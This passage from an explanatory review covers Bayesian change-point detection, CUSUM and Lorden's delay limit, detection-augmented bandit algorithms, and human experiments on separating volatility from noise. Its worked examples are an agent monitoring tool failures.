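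Adams and MacKay kept the change-point calculation separate from the model of the data, so others can replace the model. *BLAST* (Zheng and Mak, 2025) applies the run-length calculation to camera images, after first learning from reference images what edges and shapes to expect. The paper illustrates the need for this learning with 35 snapshots of a street, where a car appears in the 16th. Two older methods that ignored image structure responded slowly, while the score from a neural-network method rose considerably before the car arrived. The computation BLAST needs per step grows with the square of the number of pixels. These 50-by-40 images have 2,000 pixels, so the square is 4 million.

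In *ARCADE* (2025), a robot's controller starts with a standard model of how the robot moves and learns the difference between the model's predictions and the actual movement. It keeps several hypotheses, each a full sequence of decisions about whether a change occurred at each step. At each step, the controller adds the log-probabilities of a hypothesis's latest decision and of the latest difference to that hypothesis's score, so it never has to reprocess the whole history.

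### The reduced model of Nassar and colleagues

In 2010, Matthew Nassar and colleagues published a version that keeps a single number instead of the whole list. They designed it for a task in which people predict the next number in a noisy series whose average occasionally jumps. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) describes how they derived it from the full calculation.

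After each outcome, the model considers just two possibilities. If a change point occurred, the old estimate is useless and the outcome itself is the best new estimate, which means a learning rate of 1. If none occurred, the model should average the outcome with the earlier ones, which means a lower learning rate u. Weighting these by the probability c that a change occurred gives

learning rate = c + (1 − c)u

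Here u, the *relative uncertainty*, is the learning rate of a Kalman filter with no drift. If the average is based on r outcomes, u is 1/(r + 1), so it falls from 1/2 after one outcome to 1/10 after nine.

The model calculates the change-point probability c with Bayes' rule. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, give the formula for a task with numbers from 0 to 300:

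c = H × (1/300) / [H × (1/300) + (1 − H) × N]

N is the height, at the observed outcome, of a bell curve centred on the current estimate. The 1/300 appears because a change can move the average anywhere in the range. With their hazard rate of 0.08 and u at 0.1, the learning rate depends on the prediction error as follows:

| Prediction error | Noise with standard deviation 10 | Noise with standard deviation 25 |
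|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The Kalman filter gives the same weight to small and large errors. Bayesian change-point detection gives more weight to a large error because jumps can be much larger than the noise, so one outcome can be strong evidence of a change. This works only if the agent knows how large the noise is. An error of 50 makes a change almost certain in the quieter series but leaves its probability at about 10% in the noisier one.

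The model then updates the relative uncertainty for the next step. In the version that Jepma and colleagues use, the variance of the estimated average has three parts:

- The first is the uncertainty if a change occurred, weighted by c. It is large, because the new average rests on one outcome.
- The second is the uncertainty if no change occurred, weighted by 1 − c.
- The third is the disagreement between the two possible estimates, multiplied by c(1 − c). It matters most when the model cannot tell whether a change occurred.

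Like the full calculation, the reduced model has a learning rate that jumps after a surprising outcome and then declines gradually as evidence about the new regime accumulates. Nassar reports that it performs about as well as the full model in the number task, and that both do better than a model with the best fixed learning rate.

However, the reduced model can no longer represent different possible times for the change. In the tool example, the average run length after three failures is about 15, although the true run length is almost certainly either 23 or at most 3. An agent with the full list can later decide that the change came just before the first failure and count all three failures towards the new rate. The reduced model cannot do this because it has already combined the outcomes from before and after that moment into one estimate.

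### A wrong or unknown hazard rate

An agent that assumes too high a hazard rate will see changes in noise, and one that assumes too low a rate will miss real changes for longer. The size of the effect depends on how informative each outcome is. In the two-regime example, the agent needs the following number of failures in a row before the probability of breakage exceeds 80%:

| Assumed hazard rate | Sound tool fails 10% of calls | Sound tool fails 40% of calls |
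|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 10 |

A tenfold error in the hazard rate makes the agent decide that the more reliable tool has broken only one failure too early or too late, because each failure multiplies the odds by 9. With the less reliable tool, the decision shifts by three failures. Even a difference of one failure can matter. After two failures in a row, an agent that assumes a hazard rate of 0.1 is 92% sure that the more reliable tool has broken, but a working tool also occasionally fails twice in a row by chance.

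No single assumed hazard rate is best at every moment. In Nassar's analysis, people whose predictions fitted a high rate did relatively well just after a change and relatively badly in stable periods, while those whose predictions fitted a low rate showed the reverse.

The agent can instead learn the hazard rate, but Nassar notes that an exact solution requires at least (t + 1)³ separate predictive distributions after t outcomes, which is more than 8 million after 200. He and his colleagues therefore dropped unlikely combinations. Adjusting the settings as data arrive takes less computation. In a large 2020 comparison by van den Burg and Williams, Bayesian online detection with tuned settings did best among methods for multivariate data, according to *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021).

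Better computation cannot make up for a lack of examples. At a true hazard rate of 0.001, an agent sees about one change per 1,000 calls, so even a perfect learner has little evidence about the rate for a long time. Until then, its judgment depends mostly on what it assumed at the start.

### Outliers and heavy-tailed noise

Many versions of the method assume that noise follows a bell curve, which makes outcomes far from the average almost impossible. Real noise is often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, so the agent may mistake a single extreme outcome for a change.

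Suppose the tool's response times average 500 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and one call takes 560. The hazard rate is 0.01, and after a change the typical time could be anything up to 3,000. If the agent assumes bell-curve noise, it calculates a 99.98% probability of a change and discards its record. If the next call takes 500, it infers a second change and starts again. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) describes the same problem, in which a distant outlier can provide more evidence for two change points around it than for none.

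The paper's remedy is to give each observation its own random variance, which turns the bell curve into a *t-distribution* with heavier tails. In the response-time example, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 reduces the probability of a change after the slow call from 99.98% to 1.5%. However, the agent also detects real changes more slowly. If the typical time has risen to 560, the probability of a change is still only 62% after a second slow call.

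Wendelberger and colleagues add an outlier state as a third possible source of an outcome, alongside the old regime and a new one. They use satellite data to monitor forests in Myanmar. The software that filters out clouds sometimes misses one, causing a spike that looks like deforestation. Their method assigns outliers a fixed distribution and a fixed prior probability. It calculates the probability that each recent reading is an outlier and can remove outliers from the record. They report that it outperformed existing online methods on data from 114 locations.

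In the response-time example, suppose that 2% of calls are outliers, equally likely to take any time up to 3,000 milliseconds. After one call of 560 milliseconds, the agent assigns a probability of about 67% to an outlier and about 33% to a change. The probability of an outlier rises above 99% if the next call takes 500 milliseconds, and the probability of a change rises above 99% if it also takes 560.

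Another approach changes the Bayesian update of each regime's parameters to limit the influence of outliers. Jeremias Knoblauch and colleagues used it to build the first robust version of Bayesian online detection in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018). But their method needed several approximations at every step, which made it too slow for fast data streams.

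*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) presents a version with exact and simple updates. It fits the slope of the log-probability curve instead of its height, and gives little weight to regions far from the bulk of the data. In the paper's experiments, it was more than ten times faster than the 2018 method. The paper also tests it on the Dow Jones index on a day in April 2013 when a false message on Twitter caused a brief crash. The standard method reported three change points, and the new one reported none. Prices did move for a few minutes, so this result is a success only if a change point means a lasting change.

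*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) observes that methods built for bell-curve or similar noise often perform badly when the noise doesn't fit that assumption. It derives minimum detection delays for such data and gives a procedure that is optimal for a single data stream. The 2025 thesis *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* develops a robust update for Kalman-type filters that performs comparably to or better than earlier robust filters, with much less computation.

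Treating outliers one at a time does not handle a temporary fault that affects several outcomes in a row. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) addresses both these groups of outliers and change points. The run-length method treats every regime as new, so an agent must relearn a tool's normal failure rate after the tool recovers. Hidden Markov models allow earlier regimes to return, and *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) adds protection against outliers to such a model.

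### A change in the noise, or a slow drift

Like the stochasticity-blind learner, a change-point detector that assumes constant noise will mistake an increase in noise for a change in the average. If the reduced model assumes a standard deviation of 10 and the true value rises to 25, an error of 30 becomes ordinary, but the model still uses a learning rate of 0.37 when it should use 0.13. Even if its estimate of the average were correct, about one outcome in 22 would differ from it by more than 50, and a settled model would treat each of these as an almost certain change.

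The agent can avoid this by learning the noise as well. For the stock returns, Adams and MacKay fixed the average at zero and let the variance jump. Wendelberger and colleagues let both the average and the variance differ between regimes. When both can change, the run length shows only that something changed, and the agent has to compare its estimates before and after the change to find out what.

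Nassar describes a version of the reduced model that estimates the noise from its prediction errors. It gives little weight to errors that probably came from a change point, since they reveal little about ordinary variation. The noise estimate therefore depends on the hazard rate, the assumed frequency of change points. When that rate is high, the model attributes more of its large errors to change, so it underestimates the noise and becomes even more likely to attribute the next large error to change. In simulations with hazard rates fitted to individual people, the estimated noise after 200 outcomes ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 times the true value.

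Slow drift causes different mistakes, because the standard method assumes that conditions stay constant within a regime. It can fit a gradual rise only as a series of steps, so it either lags behind or reports abrupt changes that never happened. An agent that knows only two regimes may not recognise the drift. If the search service's failure rate creeps from 10% to 30%, successes still outnumber failures. Since each success cancels one failure, the agent keeps concluding that the service is sound, even though it fails three times as often as before. A run of three failures, which now happens about once in 50 calls, raises an alarm only until the next few successes cancel it.

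Nassar's remedy adds some drift variance at each step, as the Kalman filter does, while still allowing jumps. The drift makes old outcomes less relevant, so the model shortens its effective run length. With a noise variance of 100 and a drift variance of 4 per step, an average over 100 outcomes is only as reliable for the next step as an average over 20 would be without drift. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* also presents a method for data that change both abruptly and gradually, as part of a framework that covers many earlier methods.

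## How fast can a change be detected without too many false alarms?

The run-length calculation needs a hazard rate, but an agent often doesn't know how frequently its tools break. Methods from *quickest change detection*, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory quality control, assume nothing about when a change will come. They aim to raise an alarm soon after a change while keeping false alarms rare. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that these aims conflict, since a "trigger-happy" detector raises too many false alarms and a very cautious one is slow to notice a real change.

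### The CUSUM detector

The first quality-control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed, raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that ignoring earlier measurements can make such a chart very slow to detect small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a score W that starts at zero and changes after each outcome:

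new W = max(0, W + ln[P(outcome if broken) / P(outcome if sound)])

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The ratio is the same one that multiplied the odds in the two-regime example. Its logarithm is positive when the outcome is more probable from a broken tool than from a sound one, so W tends to fall while the tool is sound and rise once it has broken.

If a working tool fails on 10% of calls and a broken one fails on 90%, each failure adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the running score, and each success subtracts the same amount. The agent can therefore add one for each failure and subtract one for each success, never letting the count fall below zero.

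Without the floor at zero, 1,000 calls to a working tool would take the score to about −800. If the tool then broke, the agent would need about 1,000 more calls to get back to zero. Resetting the score to zero discards old evidence that the tool worked, which doesn't show whether it has broken since.

Two averages describe a detector's performance: the time to a false alarm if the tool never breaks, and the detection delay if it does. The delay depends on the score when the tool breaks, so Gary Lorden used the worst-case average delay over all possible change times and all possible outcomes before the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) also describes a milder measure by Pollak, which averages over the outcomes before the change. For CUSUM the two measures are equal, because the worst case is always a score of zero when the tool breaks.

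For the tool that goes from 10% to 90% failures, both averages follow from the count:

| Count that triggers an alarm | Average calls to a false alarm | Average delay after a break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 83,030 | 6.1 |

Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds only about 1.2 calls to the detection delay. For CUSUM in general, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

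Even if false alarms average one per 1,020 calls, they come at irregular times, and the chance of one within the first 100 calls is about 9%. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would stop needlessly about once a day. How rare false alarms should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Lorden's limit

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established how short the delay can be. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

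ln(average time to a false alarm) / D

Here D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new regime from the old, which is the average evidence that one outcome after the change gives for the new regime over the old. If every outcome is as likely under one regime as under the other, D is zero and no detector can tell them apart. For the tool that goes from 10% to 90% failures, 90% of outcomes after the change add 2.2 nats of evidence and 10% subtract 2.2, so D is about 1.76 nats per call. To keep false alarms 1,000 calls apart, the detector needs about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which takes about 4 calls.

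The table compares this with two smaller changes, again with one false alarm per 1,000 calls. The last column gives the approximate delay of a CUSUM detector that is given both failure rates.

| Change in failure rate | Evidence per call, D | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay of CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 1.76 | 4 | 4 |
| 40% to 90% | 0.55 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 156 | 62 |

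CUSUM's delay can be shorter than the formula's because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become ever rarer. At one false alarm per million calls, the delay for the smallest change is 311 by the formula and about 210 for CUSUM. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches his limit, and Moustakides later proved that no detector has a shorter worst-case delay at any given false-alarm rate, so the last column shows the true minimum. These results assume that outcomes are independent, that the detector knows both distributions, and that D is positive and finite.

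Even the best detector can catch a change sooner only by raising more false alarms. When a tool's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the best detector takes about 62 calls to detect the change, and until then the agent trusts the tool too much. Over those calls, the agent sees about 12 failures where it would have expected 6.

More known noise means a longer delay for the same rate of false alarms, as with the tool that already failed 40% of calls when working normally. For a continuous measure with bell-curve noise, D is the squared shift in the average divided by twice the noise variance, so doubling the noise's standard deviation makes the formula's delay four times as long. If a search service's typical response time rises by 20 milliseconds, the formula gives a delay of about 3.5 calls when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, 14 calls when it is 20 and 55 when it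 is 40. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series whose average shifts by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a change that is invisible to the eye and that their detector took about 500 observations to find.

Some changes are much easier to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to the moment when a language model starts to make things up. The paper estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) after that moment supplies about 3.5 nats of evidence. At one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, Lorden's formula would give a delay of about two tokens. The estimate depends on a simplified bell-curve model of the 33 features the detector monitors.

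### When the new regime is unknown

If an agent guesses that a broken tool will fail 90% of calls and sets CUSUM to raise an alarm at a count of 3, it takes 135 calls on average to notice a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%, which is more than twice the minimum.

The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) test estimates the new failure rate from the data instead of requiring a guess. For every possible time of the change, it finds the rate that best fits the outcomes since then, and it raises an alarm if any of these combinations fits the data much better than no change does. Lorden showed that for many common distributions this test reaches the same limit as a detector that knows the new regime, provided that the old regime is known and false alarms are very rare. The test needs more memory and computation because it goes back over past outcomes at every step. Veeravalli and Banerjee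 describe versions that keep only a recent window of outcomes. Conformal monitors control false alarms without assuming any particular distribution.

### Changes the agent cannot see

All of these detectors receive every outcome they need, but an agent that chooses between tools sees results only from the one it calls. Researchers study this situation as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward from it. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it can expect to lose compared with always picking the option that is best at the time.

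Suppose the agent's usual search service fails on 10% of calls and a backup fails on 40%. If the usual service breaks, the agent finds out within a few calls. But if the provider repairs the backup so that it fails on only 1% of calls, an agent that never calls the backup will never learn that it is now the better choice.

Standard bandit algorithms are prone to this error because they assume the environment doesn't change. One of the best known, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, picks the option with the highest plausible value given the data. As evidence accumulates, it tries inferior options less and less often, roughly log T times in T rounds. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that good detectors also need a number of observations that grows like log T. Collecting that many from a rarely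 tried option could therefore take a large share of the T rounds.

An agent can detect changes in some systems during normal use. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies an automatic controller whose output contains only unavoidable noise when the controller is ideally tuned. Extra variation is then a sign of change, so the controller can wait for an alarm before it experiments. This works only for changes that show up in the output.

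### Forgetting or restarting

Bandit algorithms for changing rewards discard outdated data in two main ways. The first is to forget steadily. *Discounting* gives each outcome less weight as it ages, and a *sliding window* drops outcomes older than a set number of rounds. As old results from the backup lose weight, the agent becomes less certain about it and tries it again.

Steady forgetting limits accuracy even when nothing changes. With a window of 100 calls to the usual service, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 0.03, however long the service has been stable. After a break, the window mixes old and new outcomes until 100 more calls have passed. A shorter window adapts faster but gives noisier estimates. Huang and colleagues note that choosing the window or discount well requires knowing how many changes to expect.

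The second way is *detect-and-restart*. The agent keeps all its data until a change detector raises an alarm, then discards it. Earlier methods of this kind each paired a specific algorithm with a specific detector. CUSUM-UCB used CUSUM, and M-UCB compared the average rewards in two windows. Both had to be given the number or size of the changes in advance to perform at their best, whereas GLR-klUCB, which uses a GLR test, did not.

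Huang and colleagues generalise these methods into a procedure that accepts any suitable bandit algorithm and detector:

1. At regular intervals, the agent tries every option once, whether or not it looks promising. This is *forced exploration*.
2. In all other rounds, it follows the ordinary bandit algorithm.
3. It adds each outcome to the record for that option and runs the detector on the record.
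4. If the detector finds a change in any option, the agent erases all its records and restarts the algorithm.

They erase every record because an agent that doesn't know what kind of change to expect can't reliably tell which data are still useful. After a false alarm, the agent therefore has to relearn every option, and the detector may have too few observations to catch the next real change.

### How much to explore

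Forced exploration costs reward in proportion to the share of rounds it uses, which Huang and colleagues call α. The detection delay shrinks as α grows, because the detector gets its observations sooner. The best balance makes the two costs about equal, which gives

α ≈ √(A × N × ln T / T)

where A is the number of options, N the number of changes and T the number of rounds. This leaves out a constant that depends on the problem. With 2 services, 10 changes and 100,000 rounds, α is about 5%, so the agent tries each service about once every 42 rounds. By Lorden's formula, detecting the repair of the backup takes about 15 observations at one false alarm per 1,000 tries. An agent that relied on forced tries alone would need about 630 rounds to collect them.

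The agent does not know N, so Huang and colleagues replace it with the index of the current interval between alarms. In the example, α starts at about 1.5% and reaches 5% by the tenth interval. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) instead avoids needing N by having its agent explore often after a restart and then less and less until the next alarm. A change late in a long regime can therefore take longer to detect.

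Huang and colleagues prove that, with their schedule, regret grows no faster than √(A × N × T × ln T), apart from a constant factor. No algorithm can guarantee growth slower than √(A × N × T), so the procedure is within a factor of √(ln T) of the best possible. The proof requires changes to be large enough to detect and separated by at least the order of √(T × ln T) rounds. In simulations, the procedure often recovered after missing a change, even when changes were closer together than this.

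A guarantee can also have little practical use. MASTER, an earlier general-purpose method, restarts when rewards fall outside the range that a stable environment would allow. According to Huang and colleagues, its test cannot trigger in any realistic run of fewer than 143 billion rounds. The guarantee is also in doubt, because *DARLING* (2026), which extends detection-augmented methods to reinforcement learning, identified an error in the proof.

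### How detection-augmented learning performs

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the procedure to problems with too many options to try one by one. Its method, DAL, explores a small set of actions chosen so that any detectable change affects at least one of them. For an agent that picks 3 items out of 12 and sees how each one performs, four actions are enough. Under conditions like those of the earlier proof, DAL matches or improves on the best known regret guarantees in all the settings analysed.

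In tests on nine kinds of bandit problem over 50,000 rounds, with about 9, 76 or 660 abrupt changes on average, DAL had lower regret than the competing methods, including some that received information about the changes in advance. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. When changes were frequent, it missed more of them and its lead narrowed. On nine real data sets, including news clicks and records of COVID-19 treatments, DAL came first or was very close to the best method.

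These results are weaker evidence about hidden changes than they seem. In most of the simulations, each abrupt change redrew the rewards of all the options, usually changing the agent's favourite too, so the agent could notice the change through ordinary use. When the number of actions was finite, the tested version of DAL ran its detector on the bandit algorithm's own choices as well as on forced tries, but the proof covers a version that uses forced tries alone. Forced tries were also rare. By the paper's formula, an agent with ten exploratory actions would be forced to try them once after the start and then not again for about 165,000 rounds, unless an alarm restarted it.

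In a separate experiment, DAL's detector used only data from forced tries. It found 5.1 of 9.3 changes on average over 50,000 rounds, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds for those it found. Gerogiannis and colleagues then let the agent choose where to explore. It still tried every exploratory action regularly, but used its extra tries mainly on actions whose outcomes already showed signs of a change. This raised the number of detected changes to 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 rounds, although regret stayed about the same. Over a million rounds, the delay fell from 7,482 rounds to 3,288, and regret fell by 13%.

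Detect-and-restart is less suited to gradual drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method that they set up using advance knowledge of how much the rewards would vary. With the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. As drift became faster, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three types and came within 3 to 4% of it in the third. Their explanation is that slow drift is hard to tell from noise over a short period, so an agent loses little by treating the environment as stable until the shift has built up. Fast drift can make the agent's estimates wrong before the detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart.

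## Do people and other animals tell noise from change?

In experiments, people consistently learn faster when changes become more frequent, but results are mixed on whether they also learn more slowly when outcomes become noisier. A learner who adjusts to the frequency of change but not to noise will abandon good plans in noisy conditions, much like the stochasticity-blind model described above.

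### The older experiments

In an influential experiment published in 2007, Behrens and colleagues had people repeatedly choose between two options. The better option stayed the same in stable blocks of trials and kept switching in volatile ones. People used higher learning rates in the volatile blocks. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) lists many later studies with the same result.

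Experiments of this kind were designed to vary volatility, not noise. But noise varied too, because the noise in all-or-nothing rewards depends on their average, as Piray and Daw (2024) explain in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how people respond to noise itself.

Nassar and colleagues varied the noise in 2010 and 2012, using the number-prediction task for which they built their reduced model. People's learning rates jumped after change points and were lower in noisier blocks. But the noise was constant within each block and much smaller than the jumps. Pulcu and Browning put the noise's standard deviation at 5 or 10 and the average jump at 100, so a single outcome usually revealed a change. *Adaptive Learning Under Uncertainty and Its Relation to Symptoms of Mood Disorders*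 (Shang, 2025) gives noise levels of up to 35 for the 2010 experiment, which would make some jumps harder to spot. Piray and Daw describe the evidence on noise from this line of work as relatively weak or mixed. Other researchers found lower learning rates under high noise, but they showed or told participants how noisy the outcomes were.

### Varying both at once

Piray and Daw tested whether people could separate volatility from noise when they had to infer both. In an online game, 223 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins that a hidden bird dropped. The bird drifted randomly from trial to trial (volatility), and wind blew the bags off course (noise). The instructions explained both influences but not their size. Each person played four blocks of 50 trials, one for each combination of low or high volatility and low or high noise.

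The researchers could measure the learning rate directly, as the distance a person moved the bucket divided by the prediction error. With the variances they used, a Kalman filter that knew the true values would settle at these learning rates:

| | Noise variance 16 | Noise variance 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Volatility 49 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

As with worlds A and B, people could not have worked out which rate to use from the size of the errors alone. An ideal learner's prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 9 whether only the noise is high or only the volatility is high.

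On average, people raised their learning rates when volatility was high and lowered them when noise was high. A second experiment with 420 people gave the same result. Fang and Piray later repeated the task with 2,532 people and again found both effects.

But people's adjustments were far from ideal. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the volatility coefficient ran from 0.03 to 0.06. Even if the coefficient is only half the difference between blocks, as it is under a common coding scheme, the full difference would be at most about 0.12, compared with an average of 0.38 for the Kalman filter's learning rate. People generally learned faster than was ideal, especially when volatility was low.

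People's learning rates also depended on the order of their errors, as they should, rising after two errors in the same direction and falling after two in opposite directions. Piray and Daw found that people adjusted their learning rates most, and responded more slowly, when the product of the last two errors was close to zero and gave little indication of whether volatility or noise had caused them. A simple rule that adjusted the learning rate in proportion to this product would also raise and lower it in the right directions, but it would make the largest adjustments after the largest products. A particle filter that estimated both volatility and noise showed the same pattern of adjustments as people, and it explained their behaviour better than several models that did not separate the two.

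In the first experiment, almost 30% of people learned faster when noise rose, and 35% learned more slowly when volatility rose, the reverse of the average pattern. Piray and Daw interpret these people as subgroups insensitive to noise or to volatility. But if the effects followed a single bell curve with the observed average and spread, about 33% and 35% of people would show these reversals anyway, so the percentages alone don't show that separate groups exist. Some of the reversals may also be measurement error, since each person's learning rate in a block came from only 50 trials. The second experiment gives some evidence that the reversals matter, because people who showed either one performed significantly worse than the others.

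### An experiment where noise had no consistent effect

Pulcu and Browning also varied both factors but got a different result. In their task, 70 people chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of up to £1. After every choice, people saw the amounts for both shapes. In volatile conditions, the average amount switched between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high range (60 to 75 pence) every 9 to 15 trials. In stable conditions, it stayed constant. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 35 pence. A typical switch was therefore about 35 pence, the same as the standard deviation of the high noise. In the task by Nassar and colleagues, by contrast, the average jump was 10 or 20 times the noise.

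People picked the better shape on 71% of trials and learned faster when volatility was high. But noise had no significant overall effect on their learning rates (p = 0.43). High noise was associated with significantly faster learning than low noise when volatility was low, and with somewhat, but not significantly, slower learning when volatility was high. Noise also obscured real changes, since volatility clearly raised learning rates only when noise was low.

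Piray and Daw suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement with their own findings, but neither is convincing:

- **The smaller sample.** If noise had affected people as strongly as in the first bucket experiment, a sample of 70 would have had roughly a 94% chance of detecting it. The noise also varied more in the shape task, where its standard deviation rose sevenfold. In the bucket task it only doubled.
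- **The type of outcome.** They describe the outcomes in the shape task as binary, but people saw amounts of money. Fang and Piray have since found the expected effect of noise with outcomes that really were binary.

Pulcu and Browning propose that people do respond to noise but estimate it too roughly. They compared people with an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible inference from the same outcomes. The observer raised its learning rate with volatility and lowered it with noise. Two other versions, one unable to track changes in volatility and one unable to track changes in noise, showed the reversals described earlier, and neither matched the human results.

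The researchers then made the observer's estimates coarser. The full version divided the possible levels of volatility and of noise into 20 steps each, while the coarsest distinguished only "low" from "high". For each participant, they chose the numbers of steps that best reproduced that person's choices. Like the participants, the resulting observers responded to volatility but not significantly to noise. They usually had fewer steps for noise than for volatility, and often misclassified high noise as high volatility. When the researchers sorted the trials by these observers' estimates instead of by the true conditions, people did learn more slowly on trials with high estimated noise.

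That last result is partly circular, because the researchers had picked the steps to fit the same choices. They therefore checked it against the pupil sizes of 36 participants. Pupils tend to widen when people revise their beliefs, so they should have been larger when volatility was high and when noise was low. When the researchers grouped the measurements by the true conditions, pupils were no larger under high volatility, and they were larger under high noise. Both expected effects appeared when the researchers grouped the measurements by the coarse observer's estimates instead.

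A stricter test was whether the coarse observer could explain any variation in pupil size that the full one could not. It could for noise, but only just (p = 0.04), and not for volatility (p = 0.75). A control version that made the estimate of the average amount coarse, instead of the uncertainties, explained no additional variation. The pupil data therefore support the proposal, but not strongly.

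The proposal can also explain the earlier findings. When Pulcu and Browning gave the coarse observers the number sequences from Nassar and colleagues' 2012 experiment, the observers did lower their learning rates under high noise. A rough estimate of noise is good enough when real changes are ten times as large.

### Telling a changed average from a changed spread

In the experiments so far, noise was constant within each block. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025) let the noise change at unpredictable moments, so people had to notice changes in both the average outcome and the noise.

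Participants turned a paddle around a ring to catch beams from a star, and chose between a small paddle and a large one. They earned 10 points for a catch with the small paddle and 5 with the large one, and lost 10 for a miss. The noise in the beams' direction switched between standard deviations of 10 and 30 degrees. Under low noise, a person who knew the beams' average direction would earn almost 10 points per trial with the small paddle and 5 with the large one. Under high noise, they would earn about 3.7 with the small paddle and 4.3 with the large one. The choice of paddle therefore indicated how noisy a person thought the beams were, separately from where they expected the next one.

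The two experiments had 30 people each, who all played 15 blocks of 100 trials. In the first, the average direction had a 1 in 16 chance on each trial of jumping by at least 90 degrees. In the second, it drifted a little on every trial. People responded differently to the same errors in the two experiments. With jumps, their learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error, as in Bayesian change-point detection. With drift, large and moderate errors had more similar effects, as in the Kalman filter. A model that assumed jumps matched people's learning rates better than one that assumed drift for all 30 people in the first experiment, but for only 10% in the second.

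People can also take advantage of steadier drift. When outcomes trended in one direction, Shang found higher learning rates for errors in that direction than for errors against it.

In the first beam experiment, people used the large paddle on 18% of low-noise trials and 49% of high-noise trials. An ideal learner would have used it on 12% and 63%. The timing shows that people could tell a jump in the average direction from an increase in noise. They used the large paddle more often for only about 2.3 observations after a jump, compared with about 9.6 after an increase in noise. The effect lasted longer after an increase in noise for every participant.

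This difference makes sense because a jump causes large errors only until the person finds the new direction, whereas higher noise keeps causing them on both sides. A model that assumed drift failed to distinguish jumps from higher noise. For seven trials after a jump, it favored the large paddle even more strongly than after an increase in noise.

The result does not rule out that people may be able to tell large jumps from noise but still confuse the two when they are similar in size. A jump of 90 degrees is 9 times the standard deviation of the low noise and 3 times that of the high noise. The shape task was much harder because the typical switch was no larger than the standard deviation of the high noise.

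### Can beliefs about the task explain the disagreement?

Foucault and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflicting results, based on two opposite effects of noise on learning. An error of a given size should move an estimate less when noise is high. But high noise also produces more large errors, and a learner who expects jumps gives large errors extra weight. In their simulations with jumps, the second effect was stronger, so even an ideal learner had a higher average learning rate under high noise.

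They suggest that this happened in the shape task. Its instructions said that the better option might change over time, but did not explain noise or how the changes worked. People may therefore have expected jumps and mistaken large chance errors for change points. In the bucket task, people knew that the bird moved a little on every trial, so they had less reason to read a large error as a jump.

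This explanation fits one detail of the results well. When volatility and noise were both low, the shape task produced few large errors. Raising the noise produced many more, and people learned faster. When volatility was high, switches already caused large errors, so extra noise made less difference. But Pulcu and Browning's explanation, that people mistake noise for volatility, also predicts faster learning when noise rises in a stable block. Foucault and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true.

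The beam experiments cannot test the role of instructions, because all participants were told how the beams behaved and passed a quiz on it. The ideal learner in the simulations also knew how the task worked, and it still learned faster on average when noise was high. In this account, this effect therefore depends on whether a learner expects jumps, and explaining the task would help only if it corrected a mistaken expectation.

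That expectation was partly correct in the shape task. Foucault and colleagues describe both earlier studies as using gradual drift, but the averages in the shape task switched abruptly in volatile conditions. So the two studies differed both in how the environment changed and in what people knew about it, and either difference could explain the results.

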